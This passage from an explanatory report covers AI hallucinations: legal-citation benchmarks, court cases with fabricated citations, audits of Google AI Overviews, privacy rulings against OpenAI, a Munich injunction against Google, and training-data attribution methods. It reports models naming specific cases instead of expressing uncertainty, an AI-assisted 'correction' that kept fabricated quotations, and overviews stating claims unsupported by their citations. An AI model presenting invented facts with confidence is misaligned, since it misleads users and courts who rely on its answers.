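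To test whether another model could catch the errors before a judge does, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They invented citations, swapped case names, changed page numbers, replaced words in quotations and altered what a case had decided. They also added 300 statements of case holdings that language models had written for *Large Legal Fictions*. After checking these by hand, they could confirm only 42 as free of hallucination.

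The best system, GPT-5 with access to legal search tools, found 84.4% of the errors (its recall). It found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented content, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because public databases often lack page information. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of warnings that are justified), was only 55.0%. This implies a precision of about 41%, so more than half of the warnings were false alarms. The proportion of false alarms would be higher in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors.

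A tool like this could still help a law clerk decide what to read first. The tool also found real citation errors in briefs written before language models. But it averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, and someone has to review its warnings.

Asking a chatbot to correct its own draft is riskier. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had caught fabricated quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

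### Citing without a search

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) had language models turn each of 1,000 US court opinions from the past decade into a lawyer's research question. They then asked 21 models to name, without retrieval, the cases the court had relied on. A score of 100 meant that a model had listed exactly the cases in the opinion. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80.

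If a court cited ten cases and a model lists five, one of which matches, the model's precision is 20% and its recall is 10%, which gives an F1 score of about 13. The best model's average score was only half that.

This seems to conflict with the 1.23% and 6.57% that ChatGPT models achieved on the drafting requests because the two tests measure different things. For the drafting requests, any real case with the right name passed. In *LegalCiteBench*, a citation had to match the court's own choice, so a real and relevant case counted as an error if the judge hadn't used it. The low scores are strong evidence that models without retrieval can't reproduce a particular court's citations, but weaker evidence that the cases they offer are useless.

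The researchers also measured the share of responses scoring 40 or less that named a specific case instead of expressing uncertainty. This misleading answer rate exceeded 94% for 20 of the 21 models. The instructions probably raised it, because they told each model to act as a legal research expert and list the relevant citations directly. Inviting the models to admit uncertainty lowered the rate but did not increase the number of correct citations.

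Verifying a case looked much easier than producing one. Most of the models for which Chen and colleagues list results scored between 70 and 91 when checking whether a given case was the right authority for a scenario. But one of the highest scores, 90.81, came from a very small model, with 1.5 billion weights, that had scored 0.06 on finding citations. This model is unlikely to have known the case law, so the format of the questions or the language model that graded the answers may have made high scores too easy to get.

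### How many cases reach the courts

*AI Hallucination Cases*, the best-known public count, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, collects them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He leaves out most unproven allegations and says that including the few others is a judgement call.

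The list grew from 1,352 cases in a copy from April 2026 to 2,203 in October. By 23 November it had reached 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). They are less likely than lawyers to have access to a commercial database for checking citations.

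Invented cases are only part of the total. Demir counted 933 of the 2,203 matters listed in October (42%) in which someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. Searching for the case name does not reveal these errors, so courts presumably overlook more of them than of the invented cases.

The total can only rise, so it's a poor guide to whether the problem is getting worse. The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November, 117 had been logged for the fourth quarter, a pace that would bring it to about 200. Liu and colleagues wrote earlier in the year that such filings were growing steadily, but their chart also showed a running total. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools largely explain the fall. He may be right, since the experiment with ChatGPT models went only as far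 as late 2025. But recent decisions take time to reach a tracker, so the latest quarters may look better than they were.

The list certainly omits some affected filings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three likely reasons: many errors go unnoticed, judges don't mention every error they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find online. The United States accounted for 1,116 of the 1,600 cases listed in June, partly because its court records are so accessible.

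Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate. Charlotin himself thinks there are relatively few cases. That seems reasonable given the millions of documents courts receive, but it's only an impression.

### Google's AI Overviews

Most people who read AI-generated answers see them at the top of a Google search. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. The researchers used a language model to split these overviews into 98,020 individual factual claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

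The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and gave conflicting information about 1.4%. In 42% of the overviews that the researchers could check, every claim had support. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's classifications, 20 from each category, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had overstated the support.

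The 11.0% figure is nevertheless more likely to be too high than too low. The researchers could not read cited pages on social media and video sites, which account for 14% of the links. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Weather searches also caused false alarms, because Google had shown a temperature or a chance of rain from a live feed and the cited page had changed by the time the researchers saved it. A range of 5% to 11% is a fair summary for this sample.

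Half of the searches in the sample were about sport. Only 280 of the overviews were about law and government, and trending searches on that subject are more likely to concern the news than the notice period for a lease. A website's quality was also a poor predictor of whether it supported the claims, which is consistent with Bing Chat's misuse of accurate news reports.

A second audit got a much worse result. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements that could be checked, with a wide margin of error (45% to 69%). A fifth of all statements made factual claims with no citation. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

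For health searches, the first audit had found support for 94.8% of the claims. The two figures are difficult to reconcile, but at least three differences push them apart:

- **Questions.** The first audit covered 74 overviews for trending health searches. The second used questions from a medical test for chatbots, with an average length of 44 words, and many included personal details that no single page would address.
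- **Sources.** Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues checked statements against the pages attached to them.
- **Strictness.** The second audit used a smaller program that disagreed with human reviewers on 19 of 100 statements, usually because it was too strict. The estimate of 56.7% already corrects for this. The raw figure was 47.1%.

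The lower figure is probably closer to what a patient with a complicated question would get, and the higher figure to what someone searching for a health story in the news would get. Neither figure is a general error rate for AI Overviews.

### A supported answer and a right answer

Agnoli and colleagues found practically no relationship between how well an overview's statements were supported and how accurate the overview was (a correlation of 0.01). They measured accuracy by having a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, about the same as the 39.2% scored by overviews with citations.

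The grading may have hidden a link between citation support and accuracy. Of the accuracy points the Overviews lost, 89% were for leaving out something the physicians wanted and 11% were for stating something wrong. Support from a cited page can't make up for an omission. Among short questions there was a faint correlation of 0.06. Still, if the citations did much to keep the answers accurate, a larger effect should have appeared.

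The researchers offer three explanations. The retrieved pages may be outdated or contradict medical consensus, in which case an overview could follow them faithfully and still be wrong. The model may rely mostly on its weights. Or it may write the answer first and add suitable links afterwards, which the experiments with planted words suggested can happen. Google could choose better pages in the first case, but in the other two a better page might change the citation without changing the answer.

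An audit can't distinguish between these possibilities because it only compares the answer with the cited page. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't reveal the cause. Finding the cause would require access to the system, as with MyCity's answer about tips.

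## Official records: what developers say they can correct

Regulators and courts can get some of the access that auditors lack. When someone formally complains about a false statement, the developer usually has to explain what it did in response and why it did not do more. A complainant's allegation, a developer's own account and an authority's finding are different kinds of evidence, and the cases below combine them in varying proportions.

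### The duty of accuracy

The main rule in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 gives people a right to have false data about themselves corrected. Article 15 lets them ask what data an organisation holds about them and where it came from. The regulation requires both tracing and correction, but only for data about people, so a tenant whose chatbot gives the wrong notice period cannot rely on the GDPR.

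Canada's federal privacy law requires personal information to be "as accurate, complete, and up-to-date as is necessary" for its purpose, so the accuracy required depends on who defines that purpose. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI described its purpose as building models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word. By that standard, a plausible but false date of birth might be accurate enough. The commissioners looked instead at what OpenAI allows people to do with ChatGPT. They accepted that a wedding speech needs less accuracy than an assessment of a job application, and concluded that users must be able to tell how far to trust an answer.

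### A wrong date of birth

In April 2024, the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose birthday ChatGPT had repeatedly got wrong. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identified him as noyb's founder, Max Schrems, who confirmed it.

noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) gives one side's account of what happened next. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, arguing that correction was not possible. It could block answers to prompts that contained the complainant's name, but this would have blocked everything about him and not only his birthday. OpenAI also failed to disclose what data it had processed about him or where the data came from. The company later described similar limits to the Canadian commissioners,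 which makes noyb's summary more credible.

OpenAI may have had no source to disclose. noyb itself suggests that ChatGPT lacked the necessary data and should have indicated this in its answer. In that case, the model probably produced a birth date because biographies usually contain one, and searching the training data for the wrong date beside Schrems's name would find nothing. OpenAI could still have told him which texts about him it held, but those texts might all have been correct.

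### A false murder story

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no significant public profile, asked ChatGPT for information about himself. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025, noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model. It also asked the authority to fine the company, as the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reported.

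By then ChatGPT had stopped producing the story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) explains that OpenAI had updated its model and that ChatGPT now searched the internet when asked who a person was. noyb still objected that the data about Holmen "may still remain" in the model's dataset. This was more cautious than its argument in the birthday case, where it said that blocking leaves the false information "in the system".

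It is unclear what exactly would remain. It could be a document in the training data, but noyb itself says ChatGPT made the story up, so there may never have been such a document. It could be a stored copy of Holmen's conversation, since OpenAI by default uses ChatGPT conversations for further training. OpenAI told the Canadian commissioners that for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it had used only some chats, detached them from users' accounts and filtered out certain identifiers. A later model seems unlikely to have learned the story from a single chat, though nobody outside OpenAI could rule it out.

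The weights are harder to assess, because a correct answer given with web search on does not show what the same weights would produce without it. If OpenAI's update also replaced the weights, the old ones may no longer have been in use.

A tester could switch off the search and ask about Holmen many times. If the murder story came back, noyb would be right. Its absence would be weaker evidence for OpenAI, because a model that still produced the story in an average of 1 in 100 answers would give 100 answers in a row without it about 37% of the time.

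Someone with the weights could do better by computing the probability of the false sentences, both for Holmen and for other Norwegians with equally rare names. If the probabilities were similar, the model would tend to invent crimes for unfamiliar names in general, rather than have something false stored about Holmen. Deleting data about him would not fix that tendency. The correct details about his family suggest that the model had learned something about him, although some could have been lucky guesses.

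noyb reported no test of this kind, and it could not have examined the weights without OpenAI's help. It has good evidence that ChatGPT made the accusation and later stopped. Its claim about what survived inside the system is plausible but unproven, and the change in ChatGPT's answers does not refute it.

### What OpenAI told the Canadian commissioners

The most detailed official record comes from Canada, where the federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published joint findings on 6 May 2026. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began in 2023. They interviewed OpenAI employees, obtained written answers and ran their own tests between November 2023 and May 2024.

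The commissioners found that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without measuring how often it was right about people. The company's general tests implied that 20% to 50% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and subject. OpenAI objected that those tests did not cover personal information, and cited an outside study with an error rate of 3%. That study measured how well models summarise a document they are given, which is much easier than recalling facts about a person.

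OpenAI later supplied figures for newer models, which correctly answered between 15.5% and 70% of the questions in a test about people, with an average of 41%, without web access. For GPT-5-Thinking, it reported hallucination rates on biographies of 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. Comparing results from these two different tests exaggerates the improvement. The biographies were also of notable people, about whom a model has plenty of text to learn from, so the results are a poor guide to what it would say about someone like Holmen.

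The findings on access are the most relevant to whether OpenAI can trace an error. OpenAI said that its training data has no index for looking up everything about a person, so a search needs custom engineering and a lot of computing power. The company will search for a unique identifier, such as an email address, but if it can't verify that a text concerns the person asking, it will only confirm whether the name appears in the data. Even a complete list of matching texts would not show which text caused a particular answer.

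OpenAI concluded that reversing a model's training to remove one person's data was not currently feasible. It explained that each step of training depends on all the earlier ones, so the influence of one document becomes mixed with that of others, and that it keeps no record of which data changed which weights. The experiments on unlearning test the claim that removal is not feasible. OpenAI also said that its models do not contain copies of the texts they learned from. This is in tension with the same report's list of safeguards, which includes training models not to reproduce their training data.

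OpenAI said that when it receives a correction request, it first checks that the information concerns the person who complained and that the model produces it. If the statement is false, the company may try to fine-tune the model. If that doesn't work, it blocks the information. The commissioners accepted that it may be "difficult, or almost impossible" to guarantee that a known falsehood never reappears.

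| Measure OpenAI described | What it changes | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to correct the error | Weights of the current model | OpenAI gave no success rate |
| Blocking a person's name | Questions and answers that contain the name | OpenAI's description of the filter |
| Blocking one detail about a public figure | Answers that contain the detail | OpenAI's description; the commissioners called it an improvement |
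| Prompting the model to search the web | Text in the model's input | OpenAI's lower error rates for GPT-5-Thinking with web access |
| Removing a person's data from future training | Weights of later models only | No effect on the model in use |

noyb had reported that OpenAI called correction impossible, but the company told the commissioners that it sometimes attempts correction through fine-tuning. It's hard to say how much this qualifies the earlier statement without knowing how often those attempts succeed or what else they change.

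All four offices found that OpenAI had failed to give people an adequate way to correct or delete information about themselves in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal and Alberta offices also found that OpenAI had violated the accuracy requirements in their laws. British Columbia's office found an accuracy violation where someone used an answer to make a decision about a person or passed it to another organisation. Quebec's office made no such finding, because the duty of accuracy in Quebec's law covers only information used for decisions.

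The federal office nevertheless considered the complaints about accuracy, correction and deletion "conditionally resolved". It relied on the new measures, especially web search, narrower blocking and a tool that masks private people's names and contact details in training data. OpenAI supplied most of the evidence for these measures, and the commissioners' own tests covered only the older models. Masking may also be less effective at stopping a model from inventing claims about someone than at stopping it from repeating claims in its training data. It removes true statements about a private person along with false ones, and a model that has learned nothing about someone can still make something up.

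OpenAI disagreed with the findings but committed to publishing a post for Canadians about its privacy practices and the limits of ChatGPT's accuracy, explaining its sources of training data more fully, and telling people who export their data how to challenge it. It also agreed to test a measure to stop its models from revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives, and to report to the commissioners every quarter. The commissioners had also recommended that answers include source links for personal information and a warning on any fact without an available source, but OpenAI's commitments do not include this.

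They had also recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models or demonstrate why it could not. OpenAI eventually retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which removed their weights from ChatGPT, along with any false statements those weights tended to produce. Retiring a model is a complete remedy for that set of weights, but a slow one. The first Canadian complaint dated from April 2023.

### Filtering by name

When OpenAI blocks a person, it adds their name or other verified information to a blocklist. One filter checks what users type and another checks what the model is about to display. If either finds a match, ChatGPT does not answer the question or does not show the text.

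A filter like this can quickly protect someone from a serious falsehood, even if no one has found the cause. But it can only act on what it recognises. If a user described Holmen by his town and family, and neither the user nor the model named him, a filter for his name would miss the reply.

A name filter removes true statements along with false ones. OpenAI reportedly objected to blocking Schrems's birthday in 2024 for this reason. By 2026, the company told the commissioners that it could block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest. If both accounts are right, OpenAI had overcome within two years a limit it had presented as technical. Blocking the wrong birthday would still not enable ChatGPT to give the right one, and OpenAI had not corrected the date.

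Blocking a name can also harm other people who share it. Suppose OpenAI blocked "Anna Berg" because ChatGPT had falsely accused one woman of fraud. ChatGPT would then also stop answering questions about a chemist called Anna Berg, who had never complained. OpenAI says it takes shared names into account and blocks information only when it can verify that the information belongs to the person asking.

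That caution protects the chemist but may leave the falsely accused woman with no remedy. The commissioners criticised this gap and noted that OpenAI had provided no evidence of how many requests it could verify. The company may also refuse to remove information about public figures, whom it generally identifies by whether they have a Wikipedia page. The method therefore works best for a private person with a rare name, and is poorly suited to correcting a false statement of law because no name identifies the people it harms.

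### Google and the Munich publishers

The German case involves retrieved pages, so the court could compare the false answer with its apparent sources. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted a publishing house and its subsidiary a preliminary injunction against Google. The ruling became widely known in June, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates it to 12 June, but the judgment itself is dated 28 May.

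When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". In January 2026, searches combining the two terms produced AI Overviews that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. According to the overviews, the publisher had links to other companies. According to one overview, the publisher also lured customers into subscription traps. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different business. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with that business.

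The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and pointed the lawyers to an online form, which they used. On 10 February, a search still produced a similar text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

Sometime before the court ruled, the overview changed to warn users not to confuse the publisher's shop with the dubious business. Google had withdrawn its summaries about liver tests, but in this case users received a new answer that addressed the error. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning. The judgment does not establish whether the complaint triggered the change.

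The court also partly traced one error. One overview included the false claim that the publisher charged customers for services after phone calls that never took place. The judges concluded that this claim came from the law firm's article, which was not about the publisher. The error therefore arose when Google's system combined material about different companies, much as Bing Chat had attributed false claims to accurate news reports. Correcting the article would not have helped, because it did not contain the mistake.

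Google argued that, like an ordinary search engine, it was only displaying other people's information and should be liable only after being notified of an obvious violation. The court disagreed because an overview has its own wording and structure, and this one contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The owners of those pages could not be made to retract statements they had never made, so the publishers would have had no effective remedy unless Google was liable. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

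The judges also thought that Google could check an overview by comparing it with the pages it used, and found that Google had not done so even after the complaint. Such a check is easier than correcting a model's weights. Automated comparisons make mistakes, as the audits of citations showed, but they are designed to catch claims that appear in none of the cited pages.

Google's lawyers pointed out that users could follow the links and check. The court replied that this does not excuse a false statement that is complete and understandable on its own, and that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. noyb had made a similar objection to ChatGPT's disclaimer. The Canadian commissioners gave warnings more weight, although they found OpenAI's small grey notice insufficient. After the ruling, Google repeated the argument that "people can dig deeper and verify", according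 to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

The injunction forbids Google to make or spread eight listed claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary, in the form that appeared in the overviews. Each violation can cost up to €250,000. Not every listed claim was proved false. For several damaging ones, such as the claim that the publishers ignored written enquiries, Google had to show that they were true, and a collection of customer reviews was not enough. The publishers lost on two further claims because they had not shown that one was false and the other did not appear in the overviews.

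The order does not require Google to alter a model's weights or find the cause of the error. Google could comply by checking overviews better against the cited pages, adding a filter, or showing no overview for these searches. But the court did not accept that the new text had settled the matter, because overviews vary and, even by Google's account, nobody could safely rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again. Google had not promised to pay a penalty if the claims reappeared, which would have removed the legal risk of repetition.

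Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports that Google said in June it planned to appeal and described the case as one of "specific and narrowly defined errors".

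## Experiments on tracing an answer to its training documents

The Munich judges could trace one false claim to a page that Google's overview had linked, but an answer that comes from a model's weights has no such link. Researchers have tried to trace these answers with training data attribution, which estimates which training documents most influenced an output. Most of their experiments use small or fully open models whose training text they can search, so the results show how well tracing works under favourable conditions that a town with a rented chatbot doesn't have.

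### Leaving one document out

A training document matters to someone who wants to correct an answer if the answer would have been different without it. In the lease example, the direct test is to delete the outdated leaflet from the training data, retrain the model from scratch and ask about the notice period. If the probability of "30" drops from 70% to 40%, the leaflet was a large part of the cause.

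Running this test for every document is impractical. The training data of OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 3.2 billion documents (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). Testing them one at a time would take 3.2 billion further training runs, each of which could last weeks. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same text produce slightly different models. Researchers would have to average over many runs to separate a document's effect from this noise (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Prototype Language Models*).

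Even with unlimited computing power, testing one page at a time could miss the cause. If a hundred web pages together caused the wrong answer, leaving any one of them out of training might change the answer too little to measure, although leaving out all 100 would correct it. Testing groups of pages would solve this, but there are vastly more possible groups than pages.

### Estimating the effect with influence functions

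Influence functions use the finished model to estimate how its answer would change if it were retrained without a given document. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

The calculation starts from the loss of the answer "30 days", which is −log p, as in training. The gradient of this loss, g_q, lists the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. The leaflet has its own gradient, g_m, computed from all its tokens. If the two gradients point in similar directions, an adjustment to the weights that makes the leaflet's text more probable also makes the answer more probable.

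The rest of the training data limits how far the weights can move. In an ideal case, training ends when the gradients of all the documents add up to zero, so that every weight rests where the opposing pulls balance. Now add a fraction ε of an extra copy of the leaflet. This upsets the balance by εg_m, and the weights shift by some amount Δ until the other documents pull back equally hard. The Hessian H, a table of second derivatives, measures how fast that opposing pull grows as the weights move. The new balance requires HΔ = −εg_m. Solving for Δ and multiplying by the answer's gradient gives the effect on the answer:

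Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g_m

change in the answer's loss ≈ g_q · Δ = −ε g_q · H⁻¹ g_m

Setting ε to 1 estimates the effect of adding a copy of the leaflet, and setting it to −1 estimates the effect of removing the leaflet.

In a toy model with two weights and made-up numbers, the answer's gradient is (−2, −1), the leaflet's is (−3, −1), and H has 600 and 50 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the gradients gives 6 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Dividing by the entries of H gives 0.01 and 0.02. The first weight now contributes less than the second because changing it would raise the loss on other documents more. Their sum is 0.03, so removing the leaflet would raise the answer's loss by about 0.03 and lower the probability of "30" from 70% to about 68%.

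A real model makes this calculation impossible to do exactly. With 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, describe a method called TrackStar that replaces each gradient with a compressed and corrected version:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

A document's score is the cosine of the angle between its G and the answer's G. The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, which would otherwise push long, irrelevant passages to the top. V holds the typical squared size of the gradient at each weight, and dividing by √V stops a few erratic weights from dominating. P is a random projection that reduces billions of numbers to 65,536. R approximates the Hessian. The researchers estimate it from how the gradients of many examples vary together, and tune it to give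 less weight to whatever all the test questions have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".

Researchers applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion weights and its entire training set of 365 million passages. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, an index for OLMo-2-32B would need about 750 terabytes, which is expensive, but a large developer could afford it.

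Each shortcut moves the estimate further from the original question. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, but acknowledged that influence functions match the results of retraining poorly. They reinterpreted the estimates as answers to a narrower question about small changes around the finished weights. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, got poor results in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian, training that stops before the weights have settled, and the definition of influence itself, because the weights can change without changing the model's behaviour.

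Later work is only somewhat more favorable to influence estimates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test on pre-training data, found that the documents with the highest scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the property in question. Influence scores are probably best used to choose which documents to test by retraining.

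### Searching the training text for the answer's words

An approach that needs much less computation is to search the training data for text that resembles the answer. BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, scores a document by the words it shares with a query. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less, and the formula lowers the scores of long documents. It uses nothing from the model, so it would give the leaflet the same score whether or not the model had trained on it. A high score alone is therefore evidence of a supporting source, not a causal one.

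OLMoTrace looks for exact matches in the full training data of the OLMo models, which comes to 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo-2-32B. Because scanning that much text for each answer would be far too slow, Liu and colleagues built an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match for a phrase, the software finds where the phrase would fall in this order and compares it with its two neighbours. After repeating this from every starting point in the answer, it keeps the longest and most unusual phrases, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents with BM25. For answers of about 460 tokens, the whole search took 4.5 seconds on average.

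This helps people check an answer. When OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool displayed training documents with the same words, and a user could usually open the original web page. A clerk could look for the lease error in the same way. But "the notice period is 30 days" may appear on pages from dozens of towns, and when more than ten documents contain a phrase, the tool shows ten of them at random, which might not include the town's own leaflet. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

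Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after renaming the variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many files shared, and for snippets of more than 15 tokens the tool ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo's answers to moral dilemmas. Of the words that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% were in its decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which explains part of the difference, but it is the part a reader would need to trace to find out where "30" came from.

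### When the supporting document is not the influential one

In tests, whether word matching beats gradient methods depends on how the researchers choose the facts. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three models with 1 to 8 billion weights on two collections of facts, then tried to trace the models' answers.

The older collection, FTRACE, had 285 test facts, each with ten supporting texts mixed in with thousands of others. BM25 placed between 78% and 87% of the supporting texts in its top 50, depending on the model. No gradient method placed more than 26% there. Jiao and colleagues argue that this test favours word matching, because the questions and the supporting texts often share distinctive phrases.

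A second collection was designed to remove this advantage. For each of 20 names, another name consistently replaced it in half of the training examples. For instance, Canada replaced Italy, so one example claimed that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada. The trained model then answered that Pietro Ferrero had died in Canada, although the question contained none of the words about the cheese. BM25 found only 24% to 31% of the altered examples, while a method that compares the directions of the gradients, without a Hessian, found 49% to 63%. On the largest model, however, a version that multiplied the gradients without correcting for their length did worse than BM25, and a simple comparison of the model's internal states did as well as the best gradient method.

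Jiao and colleagues also removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each fact or name and retrained the models, which comes closer to the direct test of causation. The table gives results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. LESS is a gradient method other researchers designed to select training data.

| Measure | BM25 | Gradient direction | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTRACE: supporting texts in the top 50 | 86.6% | 25.7% | 3.6% |
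| FTRACE: correct answers left after removal | 39.3% | not reported | 29.3% |
| Altered names: altered examples in the top 50 | 31.3% | 62.6% | 49.1% |
| Altered names: false answers left after removal | 27.3% | 1.0% | 23.0% |

On FTRACE, LESS found almost none of the texts that stated the facts, yet removing the texts it chose harmed the model's answers more than removing those BM25 chose. If the texts stating the facts had also been the main causes of the answers, removing BM25's choices should have done more harm.

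The sizes of these effects are harder to trust than their order. The models had given all of these answers consistently before the removal, but some would probably have changed after any retraining, and the researchers report no run with examples removed at random. The drop to 1.0% is especially surprising because the collection's size implies about 60 altered examples per name, so about 50 should have remained after the removal.

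Chang and colleagues found the same gap at a much larger scale. They gave their model 5,415 factual prompts and searched its whole training set for passages that might have led to each correct completion. BM25's top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of the prompts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar's. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the answer. TrackStar's passages raised that probability by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's by 0.83.

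This measure somewhat favours TrackStar, whose score estimates almost the same quantity. It also measures a passage's effect when the model trains on it at the end of training, which may differ from its effect the first time. But the removal experiments in *DATE-LM* do not have this weakness, and their results support the same conclusion.

In one example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa". TrackStar's top passage was about a different man, a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have learned to associate the name with Ethiopia and guessed the capital. In the lease example, the influential documents might likewise cover leases in general or other towns without mentioning the town's own rule.

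Chang and colleagues also found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew larger and trained for longer. Their largest model is small by current standards, so the passages that influence an answer and the passages that state the fact may overlap more in the models behind today's chatbots, though nobody has shown that they fully match.

### Two methods from 2026

Many auditors would accept a short list of likely sources. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how often such a list contains the right source. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist, then trained nine open models on them. Since the facts were invented, the models could hardly have learned them anywhere else.

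The researchers asked about each article in five styles: a plain question, a question with many of its words swapped for unrelated ones, a role-play, a question buried in irrelevant text, and an indirect question. The collection also included decoys that kept an article's topic and style but lacked the facts needed for the answer. The best of eleven ordinary search methods placed a correct source in its top ten results for 37.3% of answers, averaged over all models and styles. A ranking program the researchers trained on answers with known sources reached 52.2% and beat the best search method in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and style.

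An auditor who used the better method would still miss the source about half the time. Li and colleagues also had advantages that a real auditor lacks. They had recently trained their models on each article three times, the list of candidates was short, and every invented fact came from one article and its variants, whereas a real rule about leases may appear on hundreds of pages. The method ranks documents by how well they support an answer and does not measure their causal influence on it.

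Tracing can become much less accurate as the number of candidates grows. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an older gradient method, using a score that equals 1 if the first result is always right and 0.5 if the right result always comes second. TRAK scored 0.401 when each search had about 300 wrong candidates and 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. Much of the drop came from technical choices that TrackStar corrects, but the problem would not have been noticeable in the smaller test.

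Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, turn the question around. They ask how the model would treat its training documents if it had also trained on the answer. Starting from the finished model, they make two copies and train one toward the answer and the other away from it, for ten steps each. They then compute the loss of every training document under both copies. The influence score is the size of the difference:

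I(x) = |loss of x in the copy trained toward the answer − loss of x in the copy trained away from it|

This method avoids storing a gradient for every document. It assumes that influence is symmetric, so if training on the answer changes how well the model predicts a document, training on that document must have influenced the answer.

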